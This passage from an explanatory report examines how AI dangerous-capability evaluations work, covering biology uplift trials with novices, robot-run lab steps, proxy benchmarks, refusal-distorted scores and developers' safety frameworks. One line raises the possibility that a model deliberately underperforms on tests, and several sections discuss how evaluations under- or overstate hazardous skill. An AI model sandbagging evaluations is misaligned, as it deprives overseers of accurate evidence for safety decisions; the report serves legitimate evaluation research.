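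Few people finished the harder tasks, so Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five in a statistical model that they chose after seeing the data. They estimate that access to language models multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42. The 95 percent interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so access could lower the success rate by about a quarter or raise it to more than two and a half times what it would otherwise be. The estimated probability of any gain is 85.5 percent. People with access also got further through the tasks, and their completion rate was higher on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

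An effect as large as the one at the computer would have been hard to miss. The web group's odds of completing the core tasks were 5 / 71, or 0.070, and multiplying them by 4.16 gives odds of 0.293, a success rate of about 23 percent. At that rate, about 17 people with models should have succeeded, but four did. The rate is also well above the upper limit of the interval for the main result, which is 2.62 × 6.6 percent, or about 17 percent.

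The gain in growing cells could hardly have shown up in the main outcome, because most people failed at a harder step. The success rate for growing cells rose by a factor of 1.25. If nothing else had changed, the share of people completing all three core tasks would have risen from 6.6 to about 8.2 percent, or roughly one more person in a group of 77.

In an earlier pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) gave a standard three-day procedure to only ten people, all Los Alamos National Laboratory staff who had never worked at a bench. Three of the five people with OpenAI's older model o1 completed it on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without. A gap at least this large in the model's favour would arise by chance about one time in four. After a second attempt, four people with the model had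 succeeded. The paper gives a total of three for the other group, but its account of the attempts adds up to two. Experts also helped anyone who got stuck, so both groups look more capable than they would have been alone.

| Task for novices | Setting | Web only | Web and models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Computer | 5% | 28% |
| Questions about human pathogens | Computer | 10% | 41% |
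| Designing pieces of DNA | Computer | 17% | 78% |
| Growing cells | Bench | 55% | 69% |
| All three core tasks | Bench | 7% | 5% |
| Three-day procedure, first attempt (ten people) | Bench | 20% | 60% |

The larger trial's results surprised most of the people who had tried to predict them. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions. The median forecast was that 27 percent of the model group and 12 percent of the web group would complete the core tasks. Virologists were furthest off, with medians of 40 and 30 percent. But their figures imply that models would multiply the success rate by only 1.33, which is less than the other forecasters expected and close to the trial's pooled estimate. The virologists' main mistake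 was expecting beginners to find the work much easier than they did.

### Where the help was lost

The trial only partly supports the common expectation that manual skill would be the main obstacle. More than half of the web group learned to keep cells growing, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) similarly estimate, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision, or weeks without it, but needs years to learn to diagnose failures that written instructions don't cover.

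Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the trial in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* and found that many participants had gone wrong before starting any laboratory work. To join pieces of DNA, participants first had to choose a suitable method and the right pieces from a supplied set, which is purely a matter of planning. Of the 77 people with models, 60 requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of those requests as correct. But the laboratory notebooks showed that many people had requested several pieces, including wrong ones, and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempt, only 29 people used a combination and method that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded.

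The success rate at the hands-on stage was therefore 12 out of 29, or 41 percent, rather than 12 out of 56, or 21 percent. If all 60 had started with a workable plan and 41 percent of them had carried it out, about 25 would have succeeded instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who found a workable plan may also have been more careful at the bench. Even with a workable plan, more than half failed or ran out of time, so manual skill still mattered.

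Part of the problem was that the models often recommended the wrong pieces of DNA. This is surprising, because models had raised novices' scores for designing such pieces at the computer from 17 to 78 percent. But the novices at the computer could program, and they had the whole problem written out for them, which the participants at the bench did not. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the 2025 models performed much worse with poor prompts than 2026 models do. Although the two tasks look closely related, an evaluator who had used the computer task as a proxy would have badly overestimated how much the models helped novices at the bench.

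Knowing what to ask also matters with newer models. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) took 20 decisions from real laboratory records, gave AI agents the evidence available at the time and asked them to choose the next step. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41 percent of the grading criteria. They were good at interpreting earlier experiments but rarely chose the right next one. A one-sentence hint was enough to show that they had the necessary knowledge. An experienced biologist can often supply that hint, but a beginner usually can't.

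Laboratory evidence is also messier than the material in most tests. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* points out that benchmarks built on charts and images chosen for publication may miss the ambiguity of everyday results.

Beginners are also poor at spotting a model's errors. In the computer study, novices using models were right only about 45 percent of the time when they said they were completely certain of an answer. While preparing the Los Alamos pilot, the researchers tried a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, and it kept giving instructions to press a red button on machines that had none. A wrong piece of DNA is harder for a beginner to notice than a missing button.

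The Active Site participants seem to have noticed the problem. Between the second and eighth weeks, those with models came to think the models helped them less, while those without increasingly believed that models would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource. Within the model group, people who used the models more were not clearly more successful at growing cells. This doesn't prove the models were useless, because struggling participants may have asked for more help.

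People in the web group who scored higher on a general test of nonverbal reasoning were more likely to succeed at growing cells, with an odds ratio of 1.95. The ratio in the model group was similar, at 1.84, but not statistically significant. This is a correlation among people, so it gives no reason to expect that a model with strong reasoning will make its users good at growing cells.

### What the trials could have missed

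The larger trial was too small to detect a moderate effect on its main outcome. Its designers had expected 18.8 percent of the web group and 40.4 percent of the model group to complete the core tasks. Because success was so rare, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6 to about 12 percent.

Participants also had little time. Thirty-nine four-hour sessions come to 156 hours, or about a month of full-time work. Jia and colleagues estimate that learning to run a procedure in the right order and recognise its common failures takes weeks to months. Someone determined to succeed could spend longer than the participants did, and models might help either more or less over a longer period.

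The models used in the trial are now out of date. Participants got GPT-5 only about two weeks before the trial ended. The top score on the Virology Capabilities Test has since risen from 44 percent to 67, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants. They expect that a new trial could find greater uplift. But after learning the 2025 results, the forecasters predicted a median success rate of only 7 percent for people with models if someone repeated the trial in 2026. No repeat seems to have been published, so neither expectation has been tested.

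Participants may not have got the most out of the models. They received four hours of training in using them, and 40 percent never uploaded an image, although a photograph can help a model work out what has gone wrong. One of the trial's co-authors, writing for METR (2026), notes that such a trial measures a model's ability combined with the participants' ability to use it. In the months after a release, other people may build tools that make the same model more useful.

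By May 2026, no bench trial had measured how much AI helps experts who already have laboratory skills, and none seems to have appeared since. This is perhaps the largest gap in the evidence. Chan and colleagues suggest that experts in neighbouring fields may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge, as the microbiologists in Anthropic's crop-defence exercise did on paper.

The same relative gain also adds more percentage points to a skilled person's chance of success. If a model multiplied everyone's chance by 1.42, a beginner's would rise from 5 to 7 percent and a trained biologist's from 50 to 71 percent. The true multiplier for trained people may be higher, because they ask better questions and catch more errors, or lower, because they need less help. METR expects trials with experts to be much harder to run, since experts are hard to recruit and success at new research is hard to define.

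Some of the trial's limits point towards an overestimate of how often novices would succeed. Active Site supplied a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, simplified some of the work and let people do the tasks separately. Someone working alone would have to find the equipment and carry the result of each stage into the next. The trial's success rates are therefore probably higher than the same novices would achieve on their own premises, even if the relative benefit of newer models is larger than the trial found.

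### Robots in place of hands

A machine can do some of the manual work, which makes a user's success depend more on the model's skill. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on three computer tasks related to assembling DNA, including writing instructions for a robot that measures and mixes liquids. Every model outscored the median expert on all three tasks. On the robot task, experts averaged 20 percent, while two models had perfect scores in all ten runs.

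The experts, who had up to five hours for each task, were biologists with a doctorate or equivalent experience and at least two years of programming. They still lagged furthest behind the models in coding, according to SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks*, so their low scores don't mean that the models know five times as much biology. The models did worst on the one task with no published procedure.

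Liu and colleagues then checked the robot task in a laboratory. They had o4-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025, write a program for a real robot, and the robot assembled the DNA in all three runs. Sequencing confirmed the results. A person gave the model the kit's instructions and photographs of the robot, told it where the materials were and passed on any error messages. Once the program ran without errors, nobody changed it.

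The model did better in the laboratory than in simulation, where it didn't always check its own work. At the bench, the person kept copying error messages into the chat window until the program ran, which takes very little knowledge of biology. The model usually fixed each error immediately. The computer score underestimated practical performance, the opposite of what happened with the novices.

Three runs are few, however. If the true success rate were one half, three successes in a row would still happen one time in eight. The DNA also came from a commercial kit, so the model did not have to choose the pieces. About half of the Active Site participants who requested materials went wrong at that step. The experiment shows that a robot can replace skilled hands in one step, once somebody has bought it, set it up and loaded it. If newer models can also choose the right pieces, a beginner with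 a robot might avoid both problems that stopped most people in the trial, though nobody seems to have tested that combination.

More recent systems automate more of the work but still rely on skilled people. In *LabApprentice* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 wrote and ran the programs for robots and instruments, while the researchers designed the experiments and worked at the bench. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a Shanghai laboratory where agents turn plain-language requests into experiments. People built it, prepared its supplies, dealt with some equipment failures and interpreted some of the results. Turner notes that AutoDNA worked only with DNA and RNA, not with cells or animals, and that the study doesn't show that novices could do dangerous work with it.

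Models can also improve laboratory procedures. OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reports that GPT-5 made a standard procedure 79 times as efficient. This is impressive evidence of the model's own skill, but it has little bearing on whether a beginner could carry out the improved procedure or would have known that the original needed improving.

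### From a finished experiment to harm

Someone who succeeds at laboratory work would still have much more to do to cause an outbreak. Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters how likely it is that people will accidentally or deliberately cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was 0.3 percent before the forecasters learned the trial's results and 0.2 percent afterwards. Of the 65 people who answered both times, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it.

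The forecasters also considered a hypothetical future trial in which 25 percent of people with models completed the core tasks, compared with 5 percent of people without. Their median estimate of the risk then rose to 0.7 percent, so they expected a fivefold increase in novices' success to roughly double the risk. This is reasonable if some of the danger comes from accidents or from people who need no help, and if the trial's tasks cover only part of what an attacker must do. These figures are judgements, though, and the forecasters disagreed widely. In the first survey, a quarter of them put the risk at 0.005 percent or less, and another quarter put it at least 200 times higher, at 1 percent or more.

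Jia and colleagues warn against treating inexperience as protection, because they think the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills. The trial supports them on growing cells, which most participants managed within eight weeks. It gives less support to the idea that a beginner can soon complete a whole sequence of tasks, since about 94 percent of participants did not.

The number of successes depends on how many people try as well as on the share who succeed. The trial measured success among people who had already agreed to spend eight weeks in a laboratory, so it can't show whether models would lead more people to begin such work on their own. Participants with models started a larger share of the tasks than the others. If the same happened outside the trial, there could be more successes even if the success rate stayed the same.

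## What a proxy test must show before it replaces a direct one

People who hold the three views also want different amounts of evidence. Someone who believes in one general ability may accept a reliable general score as evidence of almost any skill. Someone who interprets a model's score on an expert test as they would a person's may accept a single high score, provided the questions are hard and practical. Someone who holds the contingent view requires direct results on the hazardous skill from at least a few models.

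A proxy test can replace a direct one only under three conditions. Its score must reflect what the model can do, the relationship between proxy and target must predict new cases, not just fit old ones, and the remaining error must be small enough for the decision the evaluator is making.

### When the score misstates the skill

A model that refuses a question may or may not know the answer. SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 on questions about laboratory work on viruses that experts consider especially open to misuse. The model refused 0.1 percent of the questions and scored 64.7 percent. Only two older models ranked higher: GPT-5.4, which refused 35 percent of the questions, and Claude Opus 4, which refused over 90 percent. They ranked higher because SecureBio's corrected score counts only the questions that a model answered.

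Is that a fair estimate? Counting refusals as wrong answers would be worse, since Opus 4 could then score no more than 10 percent however much it knew. But the answered questions may differ from the rest. Suppose half of a test is easy and half is hard, and a model would get 80 percent of the easy questions and 40 percent of the hard ones right, or 60 percent overall. If it refuses 80 percent of the hard questions and 20 percent of the easy ones, its score on those it answers is

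(0.4 × 80% + 0.1 × 40%) / 0.5 = 72%

If the model refuses mostly easy questions instead, the score is 48 percent. A model probably refuses the questions that sound most dangerous, and those could be harder or easier than average.

Without an assumption about the refused questions, an evaluator can only set limits. If a model refuses a share f of the questions and gets a share s of the others right, its true score lies between

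(1 − f) × s and (1 − f) × s + f

A model that gets 70 percent of its answers right but refuses 35 percent of the questions could score anywhere from about 46 to 81 percent if it answered them all. If it refuses 90 percent, the range is 7 to 97 percent, so Opus 4's high rank means very little. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) calculated similar ranges in *Safety, or Just Capability?* for a test on which one model gave usable answers only 38.7 percent of the time. They calculated each score twice, counting every unusable answer first as safe and then as a successful attack.

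Leaving runs with refusals out of the score can also discard evidence of skill, because a model may refuse and still help in the same run. On one of the protein design tasks SecureBio gave GPT-5.5, every run included a refusal, yet the model still earned points. On another, it declined to recommend a design tool and then named several correct ones.

A better remedy for refusals is to test a version of the model that hasn't been trained to refuse, though outside evaluators often can't get one. A safe proxy test also helps, because models refuse fewer of its questions. GPT-5.5 refused no questions on the Virology Capabilities Test, which leaves out openly hazardous material, but it refused so many of the protein design tasks that SecureBio could conclude little from them.

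Test ceilings hide differences between strong models. On the S-shaped curve of the Epoch Capabilities Index, with a slope of 2, a rise from 50 to 54 percent takes 0.08 units of capability, and a rise from 95 to 99 percent takes 0.83. On a test of 100 questions, each rise is four more correct answers. An evaluator who treats the two rises as equal will underestimate the stronger model, and a few wrongly marked questions could hide the difference entirely.

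Weak tools or too little effort also make a model look less skilled than it is. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5 percent of a set of memory flaws in software. Other researchers then gave the same model better tools and a better procedure, and it exploited 71 percent of the flaws on the first attempt and all of them with repeated attempts. SecureBio saw a smaller version of this problem when GPT-5.5 reasoned well about biology but lost points for errors such as wrong indentation in a program.

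Questions seen in training have the opposite effect. If a model has memorised the answers to 30 percent of a test and would get 40 percent of the rest right, it scores

0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 58%

and the evaluator overestimates its skill by 18 points. According to Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), models may solve some hacking exercises because they have seen published solutions. New, unpublished questions are the obvious check.

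Even an honest score on fresh questions can reward the wrong thing. Wang and colleagues examined R-Judge, which tests whether a model can recognise unsafe behaviour in records of AI agents at work. About 53 percent of the records are unsafe. R-Judge's main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. A program that always answers "unsafe" catches every unsafe record, and its score is

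2 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527) ≈ 0.69

That beats five of the 21 models in the study, all of which could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. On another safety test, AgentHarm, a model gets a high safety score if it completes little of a harmful task, whether it refused or failed. A weak model can therefore look safe, and caution can also make a model look less capable than it is.

A model may also deliberately do badly on a test, a possibility that OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists as a research area.

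Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests can set a lower limit on a model's ability but not an upper one, because nobody can tell whether better tools or more training would have raised the score. This rule works well for tasks a model must carry out, such as breaking into a simulated network. It is less reliable for written tests, where leaked answers or a poor scoring rule can produce a high score without the skill.

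### Whether the relationship predicts new cases

Kearns checked whether relationships between skills hold for stronger models, using the results of 4,395 models on 19 reasoning tasks. For each task, Kearns estimated the models' capabilities from the other 18 tasks. Kearns then fitted the link between those capabilities and the lowest 80 percent of the task's scores, and used it to predict the top 20 percent. An evaluator faces much the same problem when a new model is stronger than all the earlier ones.

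Kearns compared the thesis's own structural model with the principal components of observational scaling laws and with model size alone.

| Method | Average squared error on the scores used for fitting | Average squared error on the top scores |
|---|---|---|
| Structural model | 0.86 | 1.16 |
| Principal components | 0.91 | 1.47 |
| Model size alone | 1.70 | 3.56 |

The errors are on a transformed scale, so they don't convert directly into percentage points. Every method did worse on the top scores than on the scores used for fitting. The structural model predicted scores better than size alone on all 19 tasks, so scores on other tasks add information beyond size.

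The structural model's advantage over principal components is much less certain. It had the lower error on 12 of the 19 tasks, but if the two methods were equally good, it would still do at least that well 18 percent of the time. About 70 percent of its average advantage comes from a single task. Kearns's own significance test gave a P value of 0.637, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

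The structural model's error also varied widely between tasks. It averaged 1.16, but was 0.08 on questions about a table of penguins and 5.88 on questions about the order of events in a day. Kearns found that the second task relies on a capability that appears mostly in the largest models. Many hazardous skills could also rely on such capabilities, and an evaluator who expected the average error on them would be far too confident in the predictions.

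This was still a relatively easy form of prediction, because Kearns could fit the link using scores on the held-out task from about 3,500 models. An evaluator of a hazardous skill may have direct results from only five models.

When only a few models are tested, even the sign of a correlation can be wrong. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between two safety benchmarks among seven models, which looked like a trade-off. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. They then drew random groups of seven from the 18, and a quarter of those groups gave a correlation of at least 0.5 or at most −0.5. Removing one developer's models from the 18 gave a correlation between −0.22 and 0.39, depending on the developer. A correlation from a handful of models, several of them from one company, is therefore enough to justify collecting more data but not yet enough to base predictions on.

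### A proposed standard for proxies

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a proxy must predict results on similar tasks with an R² above, for example, 0.25 on held-out cases before anyone uses it for less similar tasks. The similarity of two tasks would be calculated from features such as their complexity, the knowledge and materials they require, and how easily someone could detect them.

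An R² of 0.25 corresponds to a correlation of 0.5, roughly what the American military found between written and hands-on tests. At that level, 75 percent of the variance is unexplained, and the typical prediction error is 0.87 standard deviations.

The appendix to the same paper sets a much weaker standard, a minimum correlation of 0.25. That corresponds to an R² of about 0.06, which leaves 94 percent of the variance unexplained and a typical prediction error of 0.97 standard deviations. A proxy that barely passed would be nearly useless for judging a single model.

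Even the stricter standard may be too easy to meet if the comparison includes both old and new models. Release timing and scale alone predicted 46 percent of the variance in some of Zhu's held-out scores, so a prediction based only on a model's release date and rough size could meet the standard. An evaluator should therefore also require a proxy to predict better than date and size do, and to work on whole model families left out of the fit.

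The measure of similarity needs checking too. In the paper's worked example, the proxy is planning how to make a harmless protein from mail-order materials, and the target is planning how to acquire materials that could serve a weapon. A formula turns their similarity of 0.78 into an 88 percent chance that the proxy is valid. But Vaccaro and colleagues chose the numbers in the formula for illustration, and with those numbers, even a similarity of zero would give a 68 percent chance. Experts' ideas of which tasks are similar may also be wrong for models. In *CogBattery*, for example, psychologists' categories did not clearly improve predictions.

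The hardest step in the proposal is extending a proxy from similar, testable tasks, where it has been shown to work, to a dangerous task that nobody can test. Success on the similar tasks is some evidence that the proxy will also work on the dangerous one, but the measured error applies only to tasks like those tested.

Vaccaro and colleagues would also like to forecast uplift from benchmark scores and run new human trials only for spot checks and for models with worrying forecasts. This would save months per model, but little data exists yet to fit such a forecast. Their table of published studies contains nine numerical uplift ratios, ranging from 0.94 to 2.5, across a mixture of tasks and models. The table gives no participant numbers for the studies behind seven of these ratios.

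### How much error a decision can bear

Suppose that missing a dangerous model would do 100 times as much harm as taking an unnecessary precaution. The precaution is then worth taking whenever the chance of danger is above 1 percent, so an evaluator can call the model safe only below that level. Suppose also that the target skill becomes dangerous at two standard deviations above the average model, and that scores follow a bell curve. The table shows how high a model can score on the proxy and still be called safe.

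| Correlation between proxy and target | Variance left unexplained | Highest proxy score that clears a model | Share of models cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 94% | 1.0 below average | 16% |
| 0.50 | 75% | about average | 49% |
| 0.70 | 51% | 0.5 above average | 69% |
| 0.90 | 19% | 1.1 above average | 86% |

A new model that scores two standard deviations above average on a proxy with a correlation of 0.5 has about a 12 percent chance of being dangerous. This is well above 1 percent, so the proxy gives enough reason for precautions. But the same proxy can't show that a strong model is safe, because it clears only models that score at or below average. Even with a correlation of 0.9, which few real pairs of tests reach, a proxy would not clear a model that scores 1.2 standard deviations above average.

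Using a proxy test to flag a model as dangerous takes different evidence from using it to clear the model, because flagging requires only that danger be reasonably likely, while clearing requires that it be very unlikely. Vaccaro and colleagues make the same point about uplift trials. They think a missed danger is worse than a false alarm, and want trials large enough to have a 95 percent chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter.

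They also object to treating a non-significant result as proof of safety. They recommend equivalence tests, in which researchers decide beforehand how much uplift would be acceptable and claim safety only if the data rule out anything larger. The interval from the largest bench trial in biology extends to a ratio of 2.62 on the core tasks, so it would meet a limit of 5 but not 2.

### Necessary skills and related skills

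If a hazardous task requires some easier skill, a test showing that a model lacks that skill also shows that it can't do the task, even if the correlation between the two isn't very high. For example, an agent working alone has to find a flaw before it can exploit it.

If a skill only tends to accompany the hazardous one, a model that lacks it may still have the hazardous skill. Suppose 20 of 100 models have the hazardous skill, and there are two possible proxies for it.

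| Invented result | Necessary skill | Related skill |
|---|---|---|
| Models that have the proxy skill | 60 | 40 |
| Of these, models with the hazardous skill | 20 | 16 |
| Models that lack the proxy skill | 40 | 60 |
| Of these, models with the hazardous skill | 0 | 4 |

Both proxies, the necessary skill and the related skill, correlate with the hazardous skill at 0.41, so an evaluator can't tell them apart by their correlations. A model that lacks the necessary skill can't be dangerous in this respect, but a model that lacks the related skill has a 7 percent chance of being dangerous. The related skill is slightly better for raising an alarm, because 40 percent of the models that have it are dangerous, compared with 33 percent of those that have the necessary skill.

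To use this argument, an evaluator has to show that the easier skill is necessary for the person or system doing the task. Help can make a skill unnecessary. For example, a person can point a model to a flaw it could not find by itself, and a robot can replace steady hands. The skills people need for a task are also an uncertain guide to the skills a model needs, since models often solve hard problems while failing easier ones.

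The evaluator must then show that the skill is absent, which takes more than a few failures. If a model fails 20 independent attempts out of 20, its true success rate could be as high as 14 percent, because a model with that rate would fail all 20 about one time in 20. At that rate, an attacker who also made 20 attempts would have a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Lowering the upper limit to 1 percent takes about 300 failures in a row, and even this assumes that the evaluator's tools are as good as the attacker's.

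Barnett and Thiergart add that a model may pick up a missing part of a skill from its input, much as the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* made up for missing facts when given the relevant abstracts.

The conclusion that a model lacks a dangerous capability is most convincing when the missing skill is basic, nobody can easily supply it from outside, and evaluators have tried hard to elicit it. These conditions were easier to show for the models of 2023 than they are for agents that can search the web and run programs.

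### Do warning skills appear first?

Many safety plans assume that a model will acquire a less dangerous skill before a dangerous one, so that tests can detect the first skill and give the developer time to prepare for the second. Barnett and Thiergart call this assumption unjustifiable and describe two ways it can fail.

One is that the warning skill does appear first, but the dangerous skill follows before the next test. The gap between them has to cover the time between tests as well as the time needed to build safeguards. Suppose a developer tests every three months and needs four months to install safeguards. At Epoch AI's recent rate of 14 index points a year, the gap must be at least

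14 × (3 + 4) / 12 ≈ 8 points

If progress doubles in speed, the gap must be about 16 points. Nobody can measure the gap for a dangerous skill that no model yet has.

The other possibility is that a shared cause makes both skills appear together, or the dangerous one appear first. More training on code might make a single release better at both finding flaws and exploiting them. Better tools could also reveal both skills at once in a model that is already public.

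If a dangerous skill requires the skill tested as a warning sign, models can't acquire the dangerous skill first, though both may first appear in the same model. If the two skills are only correlated, models could acquire either one first. Developers should therefore test for a skill that the dangerous one requires and that models acquire much earlier.

The record in cybersecurity is mixed. Models got partway through simulated network attacks before Claude Mythos Preview completed one, but its predecessor's near-total failure to exploit Firefox gave almost no warning that Mythos Preview would succeed. This supports Barnett and Thiergart's doubts about relying on a safety buffer of known size. Warning skills can still be useful, because a warning that comes most of the time helps a developer who doesn't treat its absence as proof of safety.

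### How developers' frameworks use proxies

Most leading developers have published a safety framework, a policy that describes which dangerous capabilities the company looks for and what it will do if it finds them. For cybersecurity, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, suggests that developers start with the amount of computation used in training as a rough signal of which models need attention. They would then compare the new model with a reference model to see whether it is materially more capable.

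The Forum recommends combining several tests to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, because one test is unlikely to be enough. It acknowledges that nobody yet knows which combination is sufficient. It also recommends checking whether a model helps with the steps that now hold attackers back, such as finding unknown flaws or moving from one part of a network to another. Skill at these steps is more likely to be necessary for an attack than a high general score. If a step does hold attackers back, an attacker whose model can't help with it is still held back, unless they can avoid that step.

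Some tests in use measure skills further removed from the dangerous capability. The Forum lists SWE-bench Verified, a test of ordinary bug fixing, among the cyber benchmarks that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI cite. Although a high score is a reasonable ground for concern, a low score would not show that a model is harmless.

Some thresholds are easier to test than others. One of Meta's thresholds is met by a model that can break into a well-protected corporate network from start to finish without help, and evaluators can simulate such an attack. Google DeepMind's is met by a model that gives enough help with high-impact attacks to add severe expected harm. To decide from a test score whether a model meets that threshold, an evaluator has to make several judgements about attackers and their targets.

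Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI plans to run frequent automated tests and less frequent, more rigorous investigations, according to AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI also treats the ability found in any one-time test as a lower limit. This is close to the approach that follows from the arithmetic, provided that a model with low automated scores still gets a thorough investigation from time to time.

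Anthropic has moved away from fixed rules. The first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* matched each level of capability with required safeguards, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. A later version allowed the company to release a model under its existing safeguards if the model was "sufficiently far away" from the next threshold, a phrase that did not specify how far. The later version therefore used test results to clear models, which is the more demanding of the two uses.

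The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says that the company cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. It recommends instead that developers make a strong argument that the risk is low. Anthropic acknowledges that companies may disagree about what counts as a good argument. The policy still gives general capability a limited role, because Anthropic must publish a new analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed. A high score then leads to more investigation, and investigating too often does little harm. However, a specialised model with an unremarkable general score could still escape attention.

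An outsider still can't tell from any of this how much error a company will accept. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. Stelling and colleagues want each measurable sign of risk to have a threshold with a safety margin, linked to a specific level of protection. But every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving them a measurable meaning.

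The assessment covers what companies wrote rather than what they do, and it predates Anthropic's 2026 policy. But because the risk tolerance is missing, nobody can say whether a proxy's typical error of 0.87 standard deviations, or of 0.44, is small enough.

### Precaution and false alarms

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra is an example of acting on incomplete evidence. When OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical cyber skill, it was already monitoring every use of the model as an agent and pausing internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical level on 1 September, after more tests. If OpenAI had waited for that confirmation before taking precautions, its staff would have spent those 25 days using a dangerous model under weaker controls.

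The first tests in this case already tested cyber skill directly, but OpenAI still needed less evidence to take precautions than to reach a conclusion. An evaluator can likewise take precautions based on a proxy result that is too weak to support a conclusion. The argument for doing so is strongest when the harm would be irreversible and safeguards take months to build.

Precautions, however, can delay development and add expense. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models and an indefinite delay to its largest planned training run. Monitoring added roughly 20 percent to the cost of the computation it covered. A security incident involving the company Hugging Face also prompted these measures, so they were only partly a response to the evidence about Astra.

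With a weak proxy, one with a correlation of 0.5, an evaluator who follows the 1 percent rule raises an alarm for about half of all models, and about 96 percent of those alarms are false. If each alarm led to a two-week pause, the pauses would add up to nearly a year for every dangerous model caught. Companies that could avoid the rule would do so, and the others would be under pressure to ignore it.

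False alarms can also reduce safety directly, because restricting a model that poses little danger slows the defenders who would use it to fix flaws.

It helps to match the severity of a response to the quality of the evidence. A high proxy score justifies closer monitoring, a limited release or an immediate direct test, all of which a developer can reverse within weeks. A long pause or a permanent restriction needs stronger evidence, unless the possible harm is extreme and no better test exists.

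That exception covers much of biology. In cybersecurity, a direct test can end an unnecessary precaution within a month, but no such test is possible for the most dangerous pathogens, so a precaution based on a proxy may have to stay. Anthropic has already committed in its policy to maintain or strengthen its present safeguards against biological and chemical weapons. A false alarm there would restrict legitimate users for years, which is a good reason to fund better trials with harmless organisms.
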